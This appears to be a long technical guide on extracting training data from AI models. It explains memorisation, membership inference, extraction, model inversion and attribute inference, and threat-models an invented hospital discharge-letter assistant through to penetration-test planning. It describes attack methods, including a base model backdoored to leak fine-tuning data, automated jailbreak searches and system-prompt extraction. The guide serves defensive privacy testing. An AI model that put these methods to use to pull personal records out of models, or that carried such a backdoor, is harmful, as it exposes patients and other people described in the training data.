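# Training-data extraction from deployed AI systems: threat analysis, penetration testing, countermeasures and legal requirements

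## How an AI model can reveal its training data

A machine-learning model leaks training data when people can use it to learn something about the particular examples its developer trained it on. Those examples may be patient records, private emails, photographs of faces or whole books. Ordinary queries to the finished model can be enough to cause a leak, without any break-in to a server. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages, and received one real person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. They chose GPT-2 because its training data was already public, but the same method applies to a model trained on confidential text.

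### Training, querying and levels of access

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. Training sets those numbers. A developer runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a score for how far the outputs lie from the right answers) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, write one such step as

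$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $m$ for the number of examples in the batch, $L$ for the loss on example $x_j$ with right answer $y_j$, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Every example adds its own term to the sum, and so leaves its own small mark on the weights.

A language model learns to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a document $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is $-\log\prod_i f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that came next. The loss is lowest for a model that has memorised what follows every opening in the training set, so the training objective favours memorisation. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats. It does not look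 anything up in a stored copy of the documents. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a reproduced passage as coming out of the parameters token by token.

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. Pre-training covers billions to trillions of tokens of general text, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as sample conversations or a hospital's discharge letters. Either stage can leave traces of individual records in the model.

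An outsider's ability to exploit those traces depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. Sometimes the output is just a label or a piece of text, but many interfaces also return probabilities. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), in which the French data-protection authority invites organisations to try out its privacy-testing software, gives the example of a diagnostic model that might answer "ill: 99.8%, healthy: 0.2%". Such probabilities can reveal training data because the model may be far more confident about a patient whose record it trained on than about another patient with the same label. With white-box access, a person can read the weights, as anyone can who downloads an openly published model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" more narrowly, for attackers who also know the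 training data and the training settings, and uses "grey-box" for the cases in between.

### Why models memorise

A model memorises when its weights hold information specific to a particular training example. A face-recognition model generalises by learning what faces look like, but it may also memorise one person's exact face, such as that of individual no. 4589 in CNIL's illustration.

Some memorisation is necessary for high accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best-known argument for this, which concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Real categories contain many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, differ by species, angle and light. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so any dataset contains plenty of cases that appear only once. Often the learning algorithm cannot infer the label of such a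 case from the other examples and can only memorise it. If the case is an outlier with almost no chance of recurring, memorising it gains almost nothing. If it belongs to a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, similar cases will turn up later and the memorised label will help. The algorithm cannot tell which kind it has from a single example, so it has to memorise both to reach near-optimal accuracy.

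Feldman also estimates how much accuracy a learner loses by not memorizing rare examples. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$), about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least $0.47/50{,}000$ to its expected error rate. A learner that guesses their labels among ten equally common classes gets nine in ten wrong, or about 7,650, which adds about seven percentage points to an error rate that could have been 15%.

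The same work gives memorisation a formal definition. Let $p_{\text{with}}$ be the chance that a model gets a given example right after training on the whole dataset, and $p_{\text{without}}$ the chance that it does so after training on the same dataset minus that one example. The example's memorisation score is the difference:

$$\text{score} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

If the two chances were 95% and 30%, the score would be 0.65, above the 0.5 that Feldman suggests as a possible threshold.

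Later experiments on images and on text support the theory, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this work, finds it unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. Secrets also differ from labels, because a stored label can improve later predictions, whereas storing one customer's card number has no such benefit for a language model. Feldman's point about examples seen only once probably still applies, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a secret from other rare strings.

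Repetition in the training set is a separate cause of memorisation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a family of openly published models, the openings of passages from its training set and checked whether each model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of exact matches rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training set, over a range from 2 to about 900 copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. In the six-billion-parameter model, it rose from 33% with 50-token openings to 65% with 450-token openings. These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately over-sampled repeated passages. They estimated that this model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

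A good model could simply have guessed some of the continuations. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since models still occasionally reproduced passages with only a few copies. Models can also piece a text together from near-duplicates, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory.

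A model can leak training data without overfitting, which means doing markedly better on the training examples than on fresh ones. Privacy researchers had long linked overfitting to leakage, and for years many developers thought their large models safe because those models did not overfit. *The Secret Sharer* already contained a counterexample. It describes a network trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one added sentence containing a social security number. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, and training stopped when the loss on held-out text was at its lowest, before any overfitting. Given the start of the added sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the network produced the remaining digits.

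GPT-2 also memorised training text, although its training loss was only about 10% lower than its test loss. Of 1,800 outputs that researchers picked out as suspicious, more than 600 were verbatim training text, and some of those strings had appeared in only one document. The gap between the losses is an average over the whole 40-gigabyte dataset, so a few hundred memorised strings barely affect it. A tester who only compares training loss with test loss will miss them.

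In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked language models through training and found that larger models memorised more of their data before overfitting began and forgot less of it afterwards. The models memorised nouns and numbers first, which is a concern when the sensitive data includes names and account numbers. However, the study defined memorisation loosely, counting a token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction was correct, so its results also include ordinary predictable language.

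A model can also store memorised text in its weights without outputting it. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels. The model then reproduced long stretches of books by unrelated authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. Before fine-tuning, the same prompts had produced almost no verbatim text, and fine-tuning on synthetic text did not have this effect. A model that outputs no sensitive text may therefore still have memorised some.

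Nobody can list everything a model has memorised, so developers measure leakage by adding artificial records, called canaries, to the training data. One canary in *The Secret Sharer* was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, the model rated this sentence more probable than the same sentence with any other number, and about 15 times more probable than the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A model cannot infer a random number from the rest of the text, so a ranking like this points to memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning, and compares the probability of the planted code with that of other codes to detect weak traces that never appear in the model's replies.

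### Four attacks

**Membership inference** means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a clinic trains a dosing model only on patients with a certain disease. Someone who already has a copy of a patient's record submits it, gets an unusually confident answer, and concludes that the patient was in the training set and therefore has the disease. The harm comes from being linked to the dataset, as it would with a psychiatric register or a dating app. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) inferred membership with over 70% accuracy for models trained on Texas hospital discharge records, with only black-box access.

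**Extraction** means getting a model to output training data word for word or nearly so. An email assistant trained on users' messages might complete one person's half-typed sentence with another person's social security number. Disclosing a secret is the obvious harm, but reproducing public information can also do damage. GPT-2, for example, reproduced a person's contact details without the context that they had been posted for a software project. Models can also reproduce whole works. *Extracting books from production language models (2026)* reports tests of four commercial models in August and September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, the share of the first Harry Potter novel extracted ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4.1 to 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the four models could continue a control book published after their training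 ended, which is good evidence that they had memorized the other texts.

**Model inversion** means reconstructing typical or actual training inputs from a model's outputs or weights, such as the face of someone enrolled in a face-recognition door lock. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart started with a person's name and a face-recognition model that returned confidence scores, and adjusted an image until the score for that name peaked. When they attacked the simplest of three model types, crowd workers could use the resulting image to pick the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time. Results for the other two types were worse but still well above chance. The harm is that someone with a name and access to the model can obtain a recognisable portrait of that person. The method recovers what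 is typical of a category, so inverting the category "cat" yields only a generic cat, and the threat to privacy is greatest when each category is one person.

**Attribute inference** means using a model to deduce an unknown fact about a person whose other details are known. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, sex and postcode could try different incomes and see which one gives the most confident prediction. Fredrikson and colleagues, who also call this model inversion, used decision trees (models made of branching yes-or-no questions) to infer whether people in a lifestyle survey had admitted to infidelity or to watching pornography. An older black-box method wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. A new white-box method, which used the counts of survey respondents contained in the published trees, produced no false positives for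 people in the training data but was much less precise for people outside it.

That last contrast separates a leak from ordinary statistics. Shokri and colleagues point out that when a model has learned a real link between visible traits and a disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about the whole population, including people whose data the developer never held, and that no protection of the training set can prevent this. The distinction is especially important for health data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests to distinguish memorisation of one patient from harmless knowledge about patients in general. *EHR-trained AI could compromise patient privacy*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Massachusetts Institute of Technology research on such models, adds that patients with rare conditions may be more exposed and that disclosing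 HIV or substance-use diagnoses is among the more harmful leaks.

Researchers published these attacks over about five years. Fredrikson and colleagues published their face and survey attacks in 2015, after an earlier study had inferred patients' genetic markers from a dosing model for the drug warfarin. Shokri and colleagues then applied membership inference, which Homer and others had introduced for genomic statistics, to the commercial machine-learning services of Google and Amazon. *The Secret Sharer* added canaries in 2018. Until the attack on GPT-2 in 2020, extraction had worked only on small models under artificial conditions or for attackers who knew in advance which secret they wanted. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction* showed that extraction also worked on ChatGPT.

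### Leaks that do not come from the weights

A chatbot that prints a stranger's phone number may have memorised it from its training data, but the same output can come from a retrieved document, the system prompt or another customer's conversation. Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and inserts them into the model's input. The operator also adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. NIST notes that users can often obtain database rows or document passages verbatim when the system should only have summarised them, and that for some models a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts. A fault in session handling can also show one customer another customer's conversation.

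Data can leak without passing through a model's output. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the news site Cybernews found that a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed more than 144,000 chat logs, though nobody confirmed malicious access. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, of the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake credential or link. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers, and attempts to use some of the credentials within hours. These planted secrets resemble canaries, but they detect people reading prompts in transit or in storage, not memorisation.

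An outsider often cannot tell whether a chatbot leaked information from its training data or from a source it retrieved while answering. In May 2026, Gizmodo (2026) covered an MIT Technology Review story about chatbots that give out real people's phone numbers, and described training data as the assumed source. The story drew on continuing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, described in the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). The assumption about training data may be right, but a chatbot with web search could also have found the numbers online. Dates help distinguish the two, because text written after training ended cannot come from the model's weights. Repeating the query with search and document retrieval switched off also helps, if the operator allows it. The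 fix depends on the source. Deleting a file from a document store stops the system from retrieving it, but deleting it from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained.

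## Analysing the threat to a particular system

A threat analysis identifies who could extract training data from a given system, how they would do it and what harm would follow. Testers need one before they start because the likely attacks depend on the system. A face-recognition door lock is a likely target for model inversion, whereas a chatbot that writes letters is more likely to output text from its training data.

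The analyst first lists the training and fine-tuning data, the people it describes, and every way to access the model. The next step is to list the possible attackers and the access, prior knowledge, budget and motive of each. The analyst then rates how much harm each attacker could do and how likely that harm is, and uses these ratings to choose tests.

### An invented example: the hospital letter assistant

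The hospital in this example and its figures are invented. The hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters, which tell a family doctor what happened during a patient's stay. Its engineers download an openly published language model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 40,000 past letters. In each training example, the input is the ward notes and the target is the letter a doctor wrote from them. The letters describe about 30,000 patients, of whom 24,000 have one letter each and the other 6,000 have 16,000 letters between them. Before training, a program removes names, addresses and record numbers. The engineers keep another 2,000 letters from the same years out of the training set.

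The assistant runs on the hospital's own server. At first only 600 members of staff can use it, through a chat window in the patient-record system. Each account can send 200 requests a day and receives text without probabilities. The hospital plans to give patients access a year later, so they can ask what their letters mean.

### The data and the people it describes

The hospital must list two sets of training data. The base model's supplier chose the pre-training text, mostly public web pages, and the hospital cannot say exactly what is in it. The fine-tuning data is the hospital's own and concerns patients as well as the relatives, carers and doctors mentioned in the letters.

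Patients can still be identifiable after names are removed from the data. Suppose the hospital reads 400 of its 40,000 cleaned letters and finds a leftover name in eight. That is 2%, or about 800 letters in the full set, but with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from roughly 350 to 1,600. Even a letter without any name can identify a patient who has a very rare disease or whose accident was reported in the local paper.

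The ward notes also belong on the list. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses controlled extraction probes to measure how much models leak personal details that appear only in their training inputs, not in the text they learn to write. Such a detail might be a remark in the notes about a patient's drinking that the doctor left out of the letter.

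### Every way to reach the model

The chat window is the obvious way for an attacker to reach the model. The hospital also has a test server on which engineers can see the model's probabilities, a programming interface for other hospital software, the file of weights, backups of that file, and perhaps a copy on the laptop of the contractor who did the fine-tuning. *AI Security Overview*, part of the open AI Exchange guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises organisations to record who is responsible for each component, since one product may combine a supplier-hosted model with others that the organisation runs or adapts itself. The hospital downloaded and adapted its model, so it has to protect the letters, the training process and the finished weights.

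Fine-tuning also bypasses the record system's access controls. A cardiology nurse cannot open a psychiatric file in that system, but all 600 staff query the same model, which the engineers trained on letters from both departments. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* makes the general point that once data is in a generative model, nobody can enforce the original differences in access rights.

The assistant also reads the current patient's notes when it drafts a letter. The overview suggests asking whether the software fetches only the notes the user is allowed to see, and whether deleting a document also deletes its stored copies. A fault in this connection can leak data even if the model has memorised nothing, so the connection needs its own test.

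Restricted access does not necessarily make a model anonymous, though the two are often confused. Patients may still be identifiable from the hospital's model even if only vetted staff can log in. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a how-to sheet on when EU data-protection law applies to a model, explains that limited access can lower the likelihood of re-identification without making it insignificant. The assessment must also cover unauthorised users and the possibility that someone obtains the model itself. Contracts and confidentiality clauses can supplement technical protection but not replace it. CNIL does accept that the answer may differ between a public model and one that a few employees use. The threat analysis should therefore treat a login as only one factor in the likelihood of re-identification, while EU rules determine whether the model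 is legally anonymous.

### Describing the attackers

CNIL asks developers to document scenarios for a range of attackers, from the weakest to the strongest, and four properties are enough to tell these attackers apart.

The analysis starts with the attacker's access, and even query access varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes interfaces by how much users can control the generation settings and whether the replies include probabilities. An engineer on the hospital's test server is in a stronger position to extract data than a doctor using the chat window, although both only send queries.

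Prior knowledge helps an attacker because extraction works better when the model is prompted with specific, complete information. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered fragments of New York Times articles by giving a model a single sentence and repeatedly feeding its output back in. A colleague who knows when a patient was admitted, to which ward and with what complaint could therefore be more dangerous than a skilled stranger.

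An attacker is limited mostly by the number of queries they can make. One staff account can send 6,000 requests in 30 days. A thief with a copy of the weights has no request limit, and their queries aren't logged. If a rented graphics card produces 3,000 tokens a second and a letter takes 500 tokens, the thief can generate 518,400 letters a day, more than four times as many as all 600 staff accounts could request together.

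Motives range from idle curiosity to extortion. The usual profiles are:

- **The curious user** tries things out at the chat window, or wants to know something about one acquaintance.
- **The customer**, here a patient, has an ordinary account, and the hospital has no power to discipline them.
- **The insider** has more than an ordinary user's access, such as the test server, the training files or the weights.
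- **The thief of the weights** copies the model from a server, a backup or a laptop and attacks it at leisure.

Many analyses leave out the last two because the team pictures an attacker typing into the public interface. According to OWASP AI Exchange, attacks are much more efficient with full access to the model. Someone running their own copy also avoids every output filter and request limit. Among insiders, the attack is useful to the contractor who gave back the letters but kept the weights, not to an administrator who can already open the 40,000 letters.

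The base model's supplier is another possible attacker that few people would think of. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2026) showed that whoever publishes a base model can plant a hidden backdoor in it and later extract the data that someone else uses to fine-tune it. In the most favourable setting, with 5,000 fine-tuning samples, the attack recovered 94.9% of the inputs perfectly. For the hospital, those inputs are the ward notes. None of the defences tested worked satisfactorily. The result does not mean that published models generally contain such backdoors, but it is a reason to record where a base model came from.

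Even a base model that nobody has tampered with helps attackers, because anyone can download the same model and practise attacks on it. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes attackers who find weaknesses in a shared model and then target the applications built on it.

### CNIL's indicators of memorised personal data

Besides identifying who might attack, the hospital needs to find out whether the model holds anything worth taking. CNIL's sheet lists nine indicators that a model may contain personal data. They help determine whether a developer needs to run attack tests.

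**Identifying data** includes names, faces, voice recordings, addresses and exact dates of birth. The hospital removed most of these but missed some. CNIL suggests deleting such details or making them coarser, for example by replacing a date of birth with an age band.

**Outliers.** Models tend to memorise rare records first. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from air pollution, trained on data from a region where some areas have few patients. An attacker could use the model's scores for those patients to find out whether they have the disease. CNIL considers the presence of outliers enough on its own to require testing. The hospital's outliers are its patients with rare diseases.

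Exact and near duplicates in the training data both raise the risk of extraction. The letters of the 6,000 patients who have more than one are a source of near duplicates, because doctors often copy the medical history from one letter to the next. A program that removes only identical letters would miss this repeated text.

**Many parameters for the data volume.** The 40,000 letters contain about 20 million tokens, so the model has about 400 parameters per token. This ratio overstates the model's capacity to memorise the letters, because the parameters also store what it learned in pre-training. CNIL sets no threshold and says that the limit depends on the context. A low ratio would not rule out memorisation, since even the small network in *The Secret Sharer* memorised a number from its training data.

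**Overfitting.** Suppose the hospital's model has a loss of 1.09 on the training letters and 1.21 on the 2,000 held-out letters, a gap of about 10%. A larger gap would be a warning, but as the GPT-2 case showed, a gap this small does not rule out memorisation.

**No differential privacy.** The hospital used ordinary training, which puts no mathematical limit on the influence of any one letter.

**Fine-tuning on personal data.** CNIL lists this as an indicator in its own right, and the 40,000 letters are exactly such data.

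**Generative use.** A model used to write text resembling its training data, such as the letter assistant, can reproduce that data in normal operation.

Published attacks on similar models can inform the threat analysis, whether they appear in scientific papers or press reports, if the context is comparable. There are many such attacks on fine-tuned language models.

All nine indicators apply to the hospital to some degree, so it has to test. Systems that meet only one or two need more judgement. CNIL describes a network that recognises household appliances from electricity use. Few homes have one particular appliance, so the network may be more confident about the homes in its training set that do, and an attacker could use this to tell which homes took part. Two indicators, rare data and a large number of parameters, were enough to call for testing in that case. A model that shows none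 of the nine may still have memorised personal data, and a few quick prompts that extract none do not rule this out.

### Checking the list against the taxonomies

An analyst working from memory will forget some attacks, and three public catalogues help to find them. NIST's taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal and gives each one an identifier. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems. OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks, one for large language model (LLM) applications and an older one for machine learning (ML) in general.

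| Attack | NIST, 2025 edition | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | AML.T0024.000 | LLM02:2026, ML04:2023 |
| Extraction of training text | NISTAML.038 | LLM Data Leakage | LLM02:2026 |
| Model inversion | NISTAML.032, under reconstruction | AML.T0024.001 | LLM02:2026, ML03:2023 |
| Attribute inference | No entry of its own; discussed under reconstruction | Partly AML.T0024.001 | No separate entry; closest is ML03:2023 |
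| Property inference | NISTAML.034 | Partly AML.T0024.000 | No separate entry |
| Copying the model through queries | NISTAML.031 | AML.T0024.002 | Unbounded consumption |

The hospital's list left out property inference, which means learning something about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Someone might use it to estimate how many of the letters mention HIV, which could embarrass a small town's clinic without exposing any one patient. NIST's index also includes backdoor poisoning, which would have led the hospital to consider a malicious supplier.

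The analyst needs to read the definition of each attack as well as its name. MITRE D3FEND's *Invert AI Model* describes an attack that exploits confidence scores. The chat window does not return these scores, so under that definition the threat comes from the test server. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* covers people who train an imitation on the model's answers, mainly to avoid fees or steal intellectual property. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a copied model can make stronger attacks possible, but OWASP AI Exchange adds that an imitation is usually not detailed enough for attacks on the training data. Theft of the actual weights is the more serious threat to patients.

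OWASP's language-model list is the least suitable of the three as a checklist. The AI Exchange overview describes it as deliberately incomplete and meant for raising awareness. The same overview has a fuller matrix that sorts threats by asset and by point of attack. Under the confidentiality of training data, the matrix includes leaks from the engineering environment, so a hospital using it would also consider the folder of 40,000 letters, which is easier to steal than anything in the weights.

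All three change, so the analyst should note which version they used. NIST's edition (Vassilev and colleagues) dates from March 2025, and its NIST web page has a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking identifiers against the body of the document. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), and MITRE's latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. OWASP (2026) published the current language-model list on 3 August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition.

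### Attacks outside research, and what agents change

Likelihood ratings should be based on what attackers have actually done, but there is little evidence of this for training-data extraction. ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. PromptRiskDB's *Infer Training Data Membership* and *Invert AI Model*, two pages in a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, give both attacks that level. insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, from another copy, marks the parent technique as "realized", meaning it has been seen in real attacks. That technique also covers copying the model itself, so the rating may not be based on attacks on training data. Copies can also lag behind MITRE's monthly updates.

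Sensitive information disclosure ranks second in OWASP's ranking, which draws on thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners' opinion and the incident record agree closely on this risk. However, the category is broad. Typically, a user types in confidential data that the system later shows to someone else, and the ranking does not show how many incidents involved deliberate extraction from a model's weights.

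The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because the hospital would probably never find out about an attack. Someone who tests whether a neighbour was in the training set sends a few normal-looking requests and keeps the answer to themselves, whereas a leaked database tends to turn up for sale.

It is also uncertain whether AI agents have made such attacks easier, and the best evidence concerns a different attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated searches for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. One model writes the attempts and another judges the target model's responses. The search needs only query access and no manual refinement. A similar loop could look for memorised letters, but judging success would be harder because an outsider has no original to compare with and the model can invent a convincing letter about a patient who does not exist.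 Agents reduce the attacker's labour but not the number of queries needed, which a limit on each account still restricts. It is therefore prudent to assume that attackers are limited by the number of accounts they can use, not by their working time.

### Rating the threats to the hospital

The hospital rates harm as severe if an attacker could link a diagnosis to an identifiable person, and as moderate if they could learn only that someone had been a patient. A psychiatric clinic should rate both as severe.

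| Attacker and motive | Access and prior knowledge | Attacks to test | Harm | Likelihood, staff only | Likelihood, with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member curious about a colleague or neighbour | Chat window; knows the person's age, ward and rough dates | Extraction from a known opening; attribute inference | Severe | Medium | Medium |
| Patient looking for information about someone they know | Patient account; knows the style of the letters | Extraction from a known opening; attribute inference | Severe | None | Medium |
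| Insurer or employer checking on one person | Borrowed account; holds an old letter | Membership inference | Moderate | Very low | Low |
| Criminal who wants records to sell | Stolen passwords; automated requests; knows no patients | Bulk extraction | Severe, many people | Low | Medium |
| Former contractor with a grudge | Kept the weights; knows the training format | All attacks, offline | Severe, many people | Low | Low |
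| Outside thief of the weights | Copy from a server or backup | All attacks, offline | Severe, many people | Low | Low |
| Malicious supplier of the base model | Hidden backdoor; needs to query the finished model | Extraction of ward notes | Severe, many people | Very low | Low |

The last two columns differ because of the number of accounts. If all 30,000 patients register, the daily limit for the whole system rises from 120,000 requests to 6 million, and patients' passwords are likely to be weaker than those of staff. The supplier also gains a way to send queries, which it lacked while the assistant was internal.

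The ratings for theft stay low because the hospital's server is no easier to break into than before. They are still worth testing, because a theft would expose thousands of patients at once and the hospital could not withdraw the stolen copy.

Harm is harder to rate when a model invents output. Vassilev and colleagues note that some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8% but could attribute them to the wrong owner. A false diagnosis next to a real name can hurt a patient as much as a true one, and a reader cannot tell whether it is false.

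### Choosing the tests

CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. Its sheet uses the example of a hospital, much like the invented one, whose language model was pre-trained on public text and fine-tuned on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the pre-training text but nothing from the medical reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed they are. Stopping is cheaper, but the hospital must then protect the model as though anyone could extract the reports. For a system that patients will soon use, the further tests are probably worth the money.

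CNIL points out that resistance to one kind of attack is little evidence of resistance to another, so each serious threat in the table needs its own test. The hospital should begin with extraction from an ordinary staff account, using openings that a colleague could plausibly know. Testers can then use the 2,000 held-back letters for a membership-inference test, because they know the model never trained on them. Finally, they should attack a copy of the weights to simulate an attack by either the thief or the contractor. Scheduling and authorisation belong to the planning of the penetration test.

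Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do, and that results may change as new attacks appear. CNIL therefore tells providers to recheck their analysis regularly and recommends giving users a way to report leaks. The obvious time for the hospital's next check is before the first patient logs in, because a test from the staff-only year would not have covered patient accounts.

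## Planning and authorising a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security within an agreed scope, and it ends in a written report. Much of the procedure that organisations use for computer networks also applies to AI models, but a single success can prove less. Getting into a payroll server proves that there is a way in, whereas correctly guessing that one patient was in a model's training data may just be luck, so a privacy test has to measure how often an attack works.

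### Break-ins, rates and open-ended searches

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008, divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the organisation sets the rules and goals, and managers approve them. During discovery, testers gather information and look for weak points. They then attack those points, and may return to discovery after a success, for example when a compromised machine lets them see others. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends in a document that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

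A privacy test of a model can follow the same phases, but the testers can't improvise as freely in the attack phase. To get a meaningful success rate, they must decide in advance which records to use, how many queries to send and what counts as a success. If they guess at random which of 100 letters were in the training set, and half were, they will get about 50 right, so the finding is how far an attack does better than that. In an extraction test, a single discharge letter reproduced word for word is already serious, but the hospital still needs to know whether the model would reproduce one of its 40,000 letters or 4,000 of them.

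Red teaming is a more open-ended search, in which people or programs act as adversaries without a fixed list of attacks. It can find failures that nobody planned for, such as an assistant that leaks more in a language the engineers never tried. It doesn't produce a reliable leak rate, because red teamers follow up whatever looks promising, and finding nothing in a week is hard to interpret. Red teaming is therefore most useful before the measured test. If a red team finds a way to extract text, testers can repeat it on a fixed sample of letters and count how many leak.

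### Choosing the target, the access and the testers

The hospital can test its fine-tuned model alone or the whole assistant, including the login, the request limits and the connection to the ward notes. A test of the model alone estimates what a thief could get from the weights, and the result holds until the engineers retrain the model or someone invents a better attack. A test of the whole assistant covers what users can do in practice and can find leaks that do not come from the weights, but its results can go out of date when someone changes a filter or the system prompt.

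The legal claim that the hospital wants to make may determine which tests it needs. CNIL has separate procedures for the model and the system. A developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous must consider that someone could access it directly, so testing through the chat window is not enough. If the model is not anonymous, the operator can still try to show that nobody is likely to identify a person by using the system. CNIL always expects attack tests for this second claim, including attempts to reach the model itself through the system. The hospital's threat table includes both thieves and ordinary users, so the hospital needs to test both the model directly and the system.

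Black-box testing shows what an ordinary user could achieve. White-box testing usually finds more, because testers can calculate the exact probability of a passage that the model might output only once in a thousand attempts. An organisation that holds its model's weights should use them in testing, since a low leakage rate under white-box attack is much better evidence that the model leaks little than a low rate through the chat window. Customers of a hosted model may only be able to run black-box tests.

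An organisation can also have its model tested without handing it over. In its call for testers, CNIL asks participants whether the testing software could load their model directly, query it through an internal interface or read predictions computed beforehand. With precomputed predictions, the hospital could run the model itself and give an outside tester only the scores.

Internal testers know the system, and using them does not expose the letters to anyone new. But the engineers who fine-tuned the model would be assessing their own work, and NIST warns against having one person both assess a system and fix the problems found. Outside testers are more independent and may have skills that the hospital lacks. They also pose risks, so NIST recommends vetting them and asking them to accept some liability for damage. A hospital could sensibly have outside specialists design the attacks and its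 own staff run them, releasing only totals.

The hospital must also decide whom to tell. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of the NIST guide, compares overt tests, which the IT staff know about, with covert tests, which only senior managers have approved. Overt tests are cheaper and less risky, while covert tests give a better picture of everyday security. A covert test of the chat window would show whether anyone notices an account that asks about the same few patients hundreds of times. It would also stop administrators from tightening the settings for the test and loosening them afterwards, which NIST lists as a common problem. In either case, the testers should record the model version, system prompt and filter settings, and start again if any of them changes.

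### Real records or canaries

To measure a rate, testers need records that the model trained on and comparable records that it did not. The hospital has 2,000 held-out letters. Of the 40,000 training letters, 16,000 belong to patients with more than one, so if the engineers chose the held-out letters at random, 800 or more of those probably concern patients who also have a letter in the training set. Letters about the same patient often contain the same copied medical history. The testers should drop the overlapping held-out letters, which might leave about 1,000. They should then pick training letters that resemble the remaining ones, because otherwise an attack may detect a difference between the two groups other than whether the model trained on them.

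An organisation that held no records out of training has fewer options. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) uses artificially generated records as the non-members, meaning records the model was not trained on. It needs only part of the training data and does not change or retrain the model. With any such substitute, an attack might appear to succeed only because it has learned to tell generated text from real text.

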